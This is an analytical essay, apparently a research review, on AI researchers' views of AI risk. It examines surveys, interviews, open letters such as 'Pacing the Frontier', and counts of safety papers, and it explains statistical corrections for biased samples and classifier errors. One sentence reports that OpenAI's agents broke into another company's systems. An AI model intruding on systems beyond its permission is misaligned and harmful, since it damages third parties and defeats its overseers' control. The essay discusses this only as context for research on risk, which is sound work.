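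These objections call for different evidence. A convincing demonstration of a system evading its supervisors would trouble someone who expects people to be able to switch the system off, but it might not change the priorities of someone who worries about corporate power.

### Reasons for concern

The main reasons for concern were Gates's two arguments, which researchers could find plausible without knowing the safety literature. Of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had not heard of AI alignment before. Half of Field's respondents expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, although 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

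Other reasons for concern don't require machines to have goals of their own. A few of Gates's interviewees mentioned power in too few hands or a race between developers. When Gates asked what they would change about their colleagues' views, 18 of the 41 who answered wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, and 13 said AI was overhyped. One of Field's respondents thought the biggest risk was that people dismiss catastrophe as impossible, a view that doesn't require thinking catastrophe is likely.

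People who specialise in safety put more weight on misalignment. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked how an existential disaster could happen, they most often described unaligned AI. A machine learning researcher who worries mainly about misuse may be as concerned about AI as these specialists but have little interest in their research.

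### Does learning about safety make researchers worry?

Field found that the respondents who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned, and suggests that doubts may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The survey asked how well respondents knew four terms. Only 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, compared with 23% for scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than humans) and 21% for instrumental convergence. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but another 16% knew a little about it.) Only 8% had the same familiarity with coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

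The link between familiarity and concern is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. More strikingly, only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But this 15% is three or four people out of 20 to 26. About seven of the group were probably safety researchers, and none of those seven can have agreed, because their average answer was only 1.29. Without them, the figure is between 20% and 25%, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Part of Field's finding is that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and worry about AI.

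Gates's interviews show the same pattern, but weakly. About 64% of those who had heard of AI alignment accepted the argument for it, compared with about 53% of those who had not. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* also found that, in the 2022 ESPAI data, respondents who had thought more about high-level machine intelligence were more likely to want safety research prioritised and to see an existential risk.

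Learning the arguments may persuade people, but all these results fit equally well if people who are already worried seek out the arguments. Expecting AGI soon could also make researchers both more worried and more curious about safety.

Familiarity with the arguments for AI risk doesn't persuade everyone. In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed people who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be safe. They included Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, who all worked on AI safety (AI Impacts, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). According to the Alignment Newsletter, the people in the four conversations it covers were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk. AI Impacts chose the interviewees for their optimism, so the interviews don't show how common such views are among experts.

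Field's survey included an experiment that could in principle separate these explanations. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four short texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a general warning about technology by Bill Joy, and a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes' reading also gives people little knowledge of a field.

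A better experiment would recruit about 800 conference authors who don't know the arguments and give a random half of them a good technical introduction to alignment. The other half would read something equally long about another part of AI. Several months later, a different team would ask both groups about AI risk without mentioning the reading. If learning the arguments makes people more concerned, the first group should show more concern, and with 400 people in each group, the surveyors would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. Concern might instead lead people to the arguments, or both effects might be real. To test this, the surveyors could record researchers' opinions first and then offer everyone a choice of readings. If concern leads people to the arguments, the worried researchers should choose the safety text more often.

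The choice of text would matter, because a technical text might persuade researchers even if a philosophical one persuaded none. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a pilot in which 28 randomly selected conference authors rated introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces written for machine learning researchers to philosophical ones. Russell's essay came fifth of eight, although it was the best received of Field's four texts.

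### When the interviewer changes the answer

Gates explained each argument before asking whether it was valid. The 58% who accepted the alignment problem had just heard a well-informed interviewer argue for it, and many may have had no opinion before the interview. The interviewer's influence on the result is larger because the count includes anyone who ever called the argument valid, even a sceptic who agreed only once in a long conversation.

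Gates acknowledged this influence in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), comparing the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are, regardless of how good the arguments are. Gates thought it helped to be friendly, to know the subject and to have a post at Stanford, and recommended the transcripts to others who wanted to do outreach to AI researchers. An equally likeable sceptic who presented the best objections might have recorded far less agreement.

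Presenting arguments can also put people off. *AI Safety Arguments* describes an online guide that Lukas Trötzmüller and Gates made from the interviews. Readers say whether they agree with an argument, and those who disagree choose an objection and then get a counterargument. Trötzmüller and Gates wondered whether offering a few fixed choices, followed by a lot of text against the reader's view, would create resistance.

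In late July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

The question did not cover which beliefs had changed or in which direction. Only 45% of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. The others may have accepted the argument later, or the conversation may have made them more confident in their objections. None of the 13 who had expressed interest in alignment research reported doing anything new. Some people may also have said yes to be polite to an interviewer they had liked. There was no comparison group to show how many researchers would have changed their views without the interview.

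Because the interviewer argued for concern, the interviews are better evidence of why researchers doubt than of why they worry. Interviewees who objected had to think of their own reasons and state them to someone who had just argued the opposite, while those who agreed could accept the reasons Gates had given. ESPAI has a milder form of this bias, since its respondents read Russell's argument, without a reply to it, before they rate the importance of the problem it describes. AI Impacts could measure the effect by adding a short objection to the argument for a random half of respondents and comparing the two groups' ratings.

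## Do researchers want AI development slowed, and what do open letters add?

Researchers who worry about AI do not necessarily want it to slow down. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked ESPAI respondents what global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio.hu, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. If at least 400 people answered the question in each round, chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large. But most of those who wanted a slower pace wanted only a moderate change.

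Respondents chose the pace they felt most hopeful about, and someone could choose a slower pace but still oppose every law that could bring it about. Because the question was about the global pace, respondents also didn't have to consider whether their own country or employer would fall behind, which is one of the main objections to slowing down in practice. Support for any particular measure could therefore be well below 34%.

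A few months earlier, the London survey asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that about four in ten said it should not, while 29% said it should. This fits the ESPAI result, since someone who is happy with the current pace can also reject "as quickly as possible".

In its survey, the AAAI asked researchers about their priorities. Of the respondents, 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder. Asked to choose, 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing AGI. The word "acceptable" makes the first option hard to reject, and a researcher who considers today's balance acceptable could choose it too, so the 77% may not all want more caution. In the same survey, 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms exist.

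### Why worried researchers may not want a slowdown

In the 2024 ESPAI, 51% of respondents gave extinction or a similar disaster a probability of at least 10%, but 34% wanted a slower pace of AI development. At least a third of the respondents who gave that probability therefore did not want a slower pace.

A researcher can be very worried about AI and still not want development slowed, because the case for slowing down depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and thinks it would still be 30% if everyone took ten years longer. Another puts it at 4% and thinks a slower pace would halve it. Only the second has a reason to want a slowdown, although the first would appear far more worried in a survey.

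Many forecasters think the speed of AI progress affects the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts rated a deadly global catastrophe about five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But rapid progress also brings more capable AI sooner, which may explain some of the fivefold difference. If so, a slowdown would postpone part of the risk without removing it.

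The extra time also has to be useful. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought slowing down made little sense because models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. By September 2026 he thought it made sense, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, because current systems provide much more evidence about how they fail. He argued that another year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially if developers spent it on alignment. A researcher could have agreed with him both times without becoming more worried, which is one reason not to treat the December 2024 answers as current opinion.

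Many of the worried respondents to AI Impacts' surveys also expect great benefits from AI, which a slowdown would delay. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases, for example, has to consider the patients who would die waiting for those cures.

Some researchers would welcome a slowdown but doubt that anyone can arrange it well. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. In response, some experts have suggested something like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who supports preparing for a slowdown, warns that a bad implementation "can make things worse".

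### A poll from October 2026

Cybernews, an online publication about cybersecurity, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2% said the development of frontier systems should slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, combines the first two figures into "more than half". The percentages fit 102 answers, so 56 people favoured a slowdown or a halt.

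If Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the usual 95% margin of error for a result near one half would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 103) ≈ 0.097

or about 10 percentage points either way. The 55% who wanted to slow or halt development could then stand for anything between 45% and 65% of researchers, so the poll would not establish a majority even under ideal conditions.

The conditions were probably not ideal. Respondents had to have published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints, but Playtech does not explain how Cybernews found them or how many others it approached. If only 34% of researchers want a slowdown, as in ESPAI, the formula for nonresponse bias shows that a poll could still report 55% if those researchers were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as the rest. That difference is quite possible in an online poll on a subject in the news.

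The sample looks less unusual on the question of catastrophe. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents gave an AI catastrophe this century a probability of at least 10%, close to the 41% of ESPAI respondents who gave that answer in 2023 for the next 100 years. Perhaps opinion on pace really had changed since 2024. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, and Amodei's essay had appeared less than three weeks before the poll. But the Cybernews question also differed from ESPAI's because it covered only frontier systems, and a researcher who develops small models for reading X-rays may want faster progress in her own field and slower progress at OpenAI. The poll is a reason to repeat the ESPAI question soon, but we can't infer from it what the answer would be.

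### What the signatories agreed to

Surveys largely miss staff at frontier AI laboratories, so their signatures on open letters are some of the only large-scale evidence of their views. How much a signature shows depends on the letter's wording and on who could sign it.

| Letter | What signatories supported | Who could sign | Checks on names | Number of people asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | anyone | organisers removed false names after publication | unknown |
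| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | AI researchers and other prominent people | names and positions are public | unknown |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | developing tools to pace automated AI development | employees of frontier AI companies | at launch, 867 names were public and 267 people were anonymous | unknown, but rough staff totals exist |

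The pause letter is the only one of these open letters that called for an immediate slowdown. It is also the weakest evidence about researchers' views, because anyone could sign it online. Some signatures were false, including one for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who announced that he had not signed.

The non-profit Center for AI Safety organised the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Peers reported on it in *Why AI Scientists Are Freaking Us Out* the day it was released. The statement proposes no measures, so people could sign it whether they wanted to stop AI development or thought their own company should reach advanced AI first because it would be the most careful. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed it, and his company kept training more powerful models. The statement is good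 evidence that many prominent researchers take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how fast they want AI development to proceed.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It says that society "may need the option to buy time", but it does not ask anyone to slow down now. The Next Web's title, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, describes the request accurately. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* misreports both the request and the signatories when it says that more than 1,250 "AI researchers" begged the government to slow AI down. The signatories include many research scientists and engineers, but also a recruiter,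 an account executive and a content producer, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day in *Pacing the Frontier*.

There is no comparable list of laboratory employees who oppose pacing. The closest thing to a counter-statement is a letter from the same month defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two causes could conflict, since it is hard to pace a technology once copies are widely available. But the letter on open models came out a few days before *Pacing the Frontier*, so it was not a reply, and The Next Web notes that the same laboratories had just championed openness. Willison found Anthropic's absence from the signatures notable, which suggests that companies were signing as organisations. Company signatures are easy to check, but they don't show how many researchers agree.

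### Why a count of signatures is not a share

An open letter records only agreement. An employee who didn't sign *Pacing the Frontier* may disagree with it, may not have heard of it or may not have got round to signing. If the 1,386 signatures it eventually collected are genuine and sincere, they show that at least that many employees were willing to support the text, but not how many others would have agreed if asked.

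The researcher Andrew Trask tried to supply the missing denominator by comparing the signatures on launch day with the number of employees on LinkedIn. The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces his figures:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
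| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These shares are only minimums. Support at the three companies could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%, and the letter alone cannot narrow that range. Even a survey with a low response rate records what some opponents think, but an open letter collects only supporters' signatures.

The floor is also only approximate. LinkedIn's totals include sales and office staff, so they can't be used to work out what share of researchers signed. Google's total of 10,219 apparently covers only Google DeepMind, but the launch list gives most people's employer as "Google" and includes a security officer from Google Cloud. Some of the 199 may therefore not be among the 10,219 staff Trask used as the denominator.

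Anthropic's employees signed the letter at about five times the rate of Google's, but support for pacing may not differ that much. The letter may have circulated more widely at Anthropic or been easier to discuss there. The number of signatures rose from 1,134 at launch to 1,224 a day later and then to 1,386, probably because more people heard about the letter rather than because 252 people changed their minds.

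### What raises or lowers the count

A short, cautious text attracts more signatures because it gives people less to disagree with. Thezvi, who supports the letter, says it is easier to sign because it separates preparing for a slowdown from starting one, uses "pacing" instead of "pause", and does not spell out the existential danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this "softpedaling" and objects that a phrase such as "address emerging risks" can mean either dealing with today's security failures or preventing machines from replacing humanity.

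The signatories' own comments support his point. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether or when a slowdown may be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. A colleague who signs as viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping". Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, writes that humanity must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. The launch list also includes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who later put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. All four count equally in the total, so a longer list may come with less agreement about what should happen next.

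Support from employers probably also raised the count. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This makes signing safe, so people who already agreed may have felt free to say so, and others who don't care much either way may have signed because they saw their chief executive on the list. A signature that an employer welcomes is weaker evidence of personal conviction than one that risks the signer's job.

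Prominent signatories also draw attention and make the position look respectable. The site lists the chief scientists of Thinking Machines, OpenAI and Meta near the top. Thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff and that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. If so, the letter is better evidence of what these companies' leaders think than of what a typical engineer thinks.

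Fear, by contrast, discourages employees from signing open letters. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about AI. The Hill reports that six of them, nearly half, stayed anonymous. When *Pacing the Frontier* launched, 24% of its signatories were anonymous. The lower share may reflect the employers' approval, but the 2024 signatories were also criticising their companies directly, which is riskier than asking the government for help. Anonymity lets frightened employees take part, but outsiders cannot check their signatures.

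### Interviews with laboratory staff

An interviewer can learn some of what a letter leaves out, and could easily tell Ball's position from Gao's. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, interviewed current and former laboratory staff. It says that the sample is not representative, so the interviews, like the letters, cannot show what share of researchers support a slowdown. But interviewees can explain which risks worry them and what would persuade them to support one, rather than only accepting or refusing somebody else's wording.

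Interviewers can also include former employees, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* was a statement by current ones. Former employees may speak more freely, but some of them left because they were alarmed. Jacob Coxon signed the letter as an Anthropic employee in July and resigned in September, warning that AI companies were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". If many interviewees were like him, the group would probably be more worried than the colleagues who stayed.

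## What can be learned from counting safety papers?

Counting papers avoids nonresponse bias because it doesn't depend on anyone answering a survey. But counters must decide which papers are about safety, and their results can differ greatly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that safety's share of accepted papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rose about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that the share of papers on "responsible AI", which includes safety, has stayed flat at the same conferences since 2019.

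### How to count safety papers

Anyone who counts papers must first choose a corpus, the collection of papers to search. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses one with over 260 million publications from six databases, according to CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*. The papers accepted at a few conferences form a much smaller corpus, but their authors are the people ESPAI surveys.

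ETO's *How we define AI safety* uses the term for research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes work on alignment, robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, bias and even training users. The definition usually excludes research agendas and polls of researchers. Papers that mainly reframe a problem are also less likely to qualify, so the count could miss some of the more philosophical writing on alignment.

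The simplest way to find papers that fit a definition is to search for keywords. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety terms include "reward hacking" and "loss of control", but also "testing" and "validation", which machine learning researchers use in papers on almost any subject.

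A trained classifier can use more than single words. ETO's colleagues at CSET labelled some articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules to label many more, kept only the rules whose flags were right at least 74% of the time, and trained a classifier on the results. The team behind the LessWrong post instead gave a language model written instructions and the title and abstract of every paper.

Citation links can reveal related papers that use different words. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups papers by their citations to identify eight clusters with a significant amount of research on robustness, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or reward learning (getting a system to learn what people want). But a cluster also contains papers on other subjects. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes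 a similar study that selected 18 clusters because at least 25% of the articles in each matched terms for trustworthy AI, so most of the articles in some clusters may not have matched.

Conferences usually ask authors to label each paper with a subject area when they submit it, so we can use these labels instead of guessing what a paper is about. But the organisers write the list of areas, and if they put safety, fairness and privacy in one area, we can't tell from the labels how many of its papers are about safety.

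Finally, someone should check a sample by hand and divide the number of safety papers by the total number of papers in the corpus. The hand check is especially important because safety papers are rare.

### When most of the matches are wrong

A classifier that makes few mistakes on any one kind of paper can still overcount safety papers, and this problem is common. Suppose a conference publishes 10,000 papers, of which 200 (2%) are about safety. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% finds 180 of the 200. If its specificity is 98%, it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,800 papers, or 196. In total it flags 376 papers, and more than half of those aren't about safety. The resulting estimate is 3.8%, nearly twice the true share, because there are 49 other papers for every safety paper and even a low error rate on them adds many false positives.

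If *p* is the true share, *a* the sensitivity and *b* the specificity, the classifier flags a share

*f* = *ap* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*f* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0176 / 0.88 = 0.02, the true 2%.

The correction works only if the estimate of specificity is accurate. With a specificity of 97%, the same 3.76% would imply a true share of 0.9%, and with 98.5% it would imply 2.6%. Measuring the specificity to within half a percentage point would require reading about 3,000 papers that are not about safety. It is usually easier to read a sample of the flagged papers, multiply the flagged share by the proportion of the sample that was flagged correctly, and divide by the sensitivity.

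An error rate from a specially assembled test set also can't simply go into the formula for a whole conference. Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The safety terms caught 90.67% of the safety papers, but the false positive rate was 41.3%. The rate for ordinary conference papers must be lower, because only 13% of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers in their corpus matched any term from either of their keyword lists. Perhaps the ethics papers in the test produced many of the false matches, since they share some vocabulary with safety papers.

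The keywords also matched papers that weren't about safety, so Roytburg and Miller had a language model judge each match, and it rejected nearly half of them. Two people checked 120 of its decisions. One agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. This suggests that the model judged most matches correctly, but it doesn't measure how many safety papers the keywords missed. The model rejected 47% of the matches from NeurIPS but only 2% of those from ICLR. The two conferences publish similar papers, so the keyword and model filters may have worked differently on each.

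### How far the share depends on the definition

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO warns that the numbers are estimates and that its classifier produces some false positives. The count covers only articles with English titles and abstracts.

ETO has since extended its data to 2024. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be nearly 3%, but these figures are too rough to show that it has risen from 2%.

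Stanford HAI uses keywords to count accepted papers on responsible AI, which it divides into privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. In 2025 these papers made up about 8% of the total at each of the large general conferences.

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 venues in machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. The search covered 2020 to 2025, except for the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML. They kept 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both.

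The LessWrong post defines safety the most narrowly of the four. A language model sorted 55,794 papers into "AI safety (frontier & misalignment)", truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Only the first category, with 2,328 papers, counts as safety. I calculated some of the shares in the table below from the published numbers.

| Count | What it includes | Corpus | Period | Share of papers |
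|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | safety, broadly defined | AI articles in English | 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| Stanford HAI | responsible AI | AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each separately | 2025 | 7.6–8% |
| Roytburg and Miller | safety or ethics | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 2020–2025 | 6.0% |
| Roytburg and Miller | papers matching only safety terms | all 12 venues | 2020–2025 | 2.8% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | safety, narrowly defined | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
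| the same | without interpretability and adversarial robustness | the same | 2019–2026 | 2.5% |
| the same | only scheming and deception, control, and model organisms | the same | 2019–2026 | 0.09% |

ETO uses the broadest definition of safety but finds one of the lowest shares of safety papers, because its corpus includes a huge number of articles that apply AI in other fields. Someone who trains a model to read X-rays adds to the total but is unlikely to write about safety. ETO's 2% is therefore a poor guide to how much researchers at the main conferences work on safety.

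The last three rows come from the same papers and the same classifier, but the share falls from 4.2% to 0.09% as the definition narrows. The last row covers 48 papers over eight years, in the research closest to Russell's argument about machines that pursue the wrong goals. This research includes ways to keep control of a system that may be working against its developers, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them.

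### Has the share of safety papers grown?

The number of safety papers can rise just because a conference gets bigger. If a conference grew from 2,000 papers, 40 of them on safety, to 5,000 papers, 150 of them on safety, the count would be 3.75 times as high, but the share would have risen only from 2% to 3%. Had the share stayed at 2%, there would have been 100 safety papers, so 60 of the 110 additional safety papers reflect the growth of the conference and 50 reflect the higher share.

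At the six conferences Stanford HAI tracks, the number of responsible AI papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, a factor of 4.6. Over the same years, the total number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rose by a factor of 4.5, so almost the whole increase in responsible AI papers could be due to growth of the conferences.

The LessWrong post shows a very different trend:

| Year | Share on safety | Papers on safety | All accepted papers |
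|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

If the share had stayed at its 2019 level, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999.

False positives can't explain much of the rise unless they have become more common. The classifier flagged about 0.3% of papers in 2019, including any it flagged by mistake, so its false positive rate that year was at most about 0.3%. At the same rate, false positives would account for only 0.3 points of the 8.3% in 2026. But the rate may have risen, because a 2026 paper about getting a chatbot to follow instructions is easier to mistake for a safety paper than a 2019 paper about recognising cats.

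The two sources give similar counts for 2025 but very different ones for 2019. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences, and the LessWrong post counts 744 safety papers at three. For 2019, their counts are 162 and 9.

The two counts most likely differ because they treat older research differently. A researcher might have spent 2019 making image classifiers harder to fool with stickers on road signs, and now work on stopping users from tricking chatbots into giving dangerous advice. Stanford HAI's keywords would probably catch both projects. The LessWrong post's category is for advanced AI and misalignment, so it would probably include only the second. The researcher would then appear as a newcomer to safety in the LessWrong count but not in Stanford HAI's, even though both projects are about how systems behave under attack.

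Keyword searches can also hide real growth. With the invented classifier from before, a rise in the true share from 1% to 3% would look like a rise from 2.9% to 4.6%, because the classifier adds roughly the same number of false matches each time. This may partly explain why Stanford HAI's share looks so flat. I think the safest conclusion is that research on the safety of advanced AI has grown much faster than the field, especially since 2023, but that we can't tell whether researchers have become more interested in making AI systems reliable and fair in general.

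### One safety literature or two?

A broad count of safety papers includes work by people who may worry about different things. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. They interpret this as a divide between one community concerned with control and catastrophic risk and another concerned with bias and present harms.

The 83.1% probably overstates the divide. Of the authors with at least two papers in the data, 51% had matched terms from both fields, and the 83.1% may leave out their collaborations. The researchers also found that chains of up to five collaborations connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers are no closer to each other than they are to safety researchers.

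Stanford HAI's 8% includes 462 papers on fairness and bias, whose authors may see the worry about losing control of AI as a distraction, so it doesn't measure how many researchers share that worry. But a count that leaves out fairness papers will miss people who would tell ESPAI that they do safety research, since the survey defines it broadly.

### Why a paper is not a vote

In 2024, 72% of ESPAI respondents wanted society to prioritise safety research more, but only about 4% of that year's conference papers were on safety in the narrow sense. These figures are compatible because researchers specialise. Even if all of them considered safety very important, most would still work on something else. There is no agreed figure for how many safety papers researchers would write if they were worried about safety.

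Opinions and papers also changed at different times. Support for more safety research rose by about 20 points between 2016 and 2022, when safety papers still made up 1% or less of all papers. Support has barely risen since, while the share of safety papers has grown about eightfold. Perhaps researchers changed their minds some time before they changed their projects. But new technology could have produced the same growth without any further change of opinion. Once chatbots were widely available, almost any university group could try to make one fail and write a paper about it. According to ETO, the number of articles on large language models grew 886% between 2019 and 2024. Many researchers follow a popular subject because reviewers and employers are interested in it.

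Grants for safety work could draw in researchers who have no strong opinion about it. The LessWrong team checked about 2,300 safety papers against a list of safety organisations and funders, and found links in about 600. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120. But the share of papers with such links fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers with no visible connection to the organisations on the list. They may still have had other funding that favoured safety, such as a government grant or a company's budget, and the search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations.

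An author list doesn't show who chose the paper's subject. A doctoral student often works on whatever the supervisor has money and ideas for. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 78% of the 20,690 authors appear on only one safety or ethics paper. Some are newcomers who will write more, but others were probably students on a single project or colleagues who helped with the statistics.

The number of papers labelled as safety research can change even if the research doesn't. Interpretability is the largest topic in the LessWrong post's count, with 657 papers, or 28%. Some researchers study the inside of a neural network because they hope to catch it deceiving people, and others because they want to know how it works. Both groups may run the same experiments, and either could mention safety in the abstract if they think reviewers will like it. *A genealogy of AI safety* points out that the UK's AI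 Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. If researchers also drop the word "safety" while continuing the same work, keyword counts will fall.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The method came partly out of safety research, and *A genealogy of AI safety* describes it as having been absorbed into mainstream machine learning. A company needs something like it to make a chatbot that customers will pay for. The LessWrong post counts 457 papers on alignment training, and at least some of their authors must have been more interested in making a helpful product than in preventing harm.

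Paper counts miss research that companies keep to themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. We don't know how much more these companies did internally. Conference counts may also miss work published as company reports, blog posts or workshop papers. This probably explains some of the scarcity of papers on control and model organisms, so we can't conclude from 14 papers that hardly anyone works on these topics.

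### Submissions or acceptances?

All the conference counts above use accepted papers, because conferences publish complete lists of them. Submissions would be better evidence of authors' interests, because reviewers have not yet selected among them.

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions, of which 500 (5%) are about safety. If reviewers accept 30% of the safety papers and 24% of the others, safety papers make up 6.2% of accepted papers. If reviewers accept only 18% of the safety papers and still 24% of the others, the share is 3.8%. Someone who saw only the accepted papers might mistake a change in reviewers' decisions for a change in authors' interest.

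Safety papers must make up a larger share of submissions than they used to, because reviewers' preferences can't explain the whole rise in the LessWrong post's figures. Safety went from 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026. If its share of submissions hadn't changed, safety papers' chances of acceptance, relative to other papers', would have had to rise nearly sixfold. The conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions overall, so if safety papers had done about as well as others in 2023, they would now need an acceptance rate above 100%.

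Counts of submissions have their own bias, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. If reviewers reject safety papers more often than others, the same papers will be counted several times and the totals will overstate interest. A careful count would remove the repeats by matching titles and authors across conferences. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions as well as its accepted ones, so anyone could run the LessWrong post's classifier on both and see whether reviewers have accepted safety papers more or less often than other papers.

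## What do papers say about harm when authors must, or need not, discuss it?

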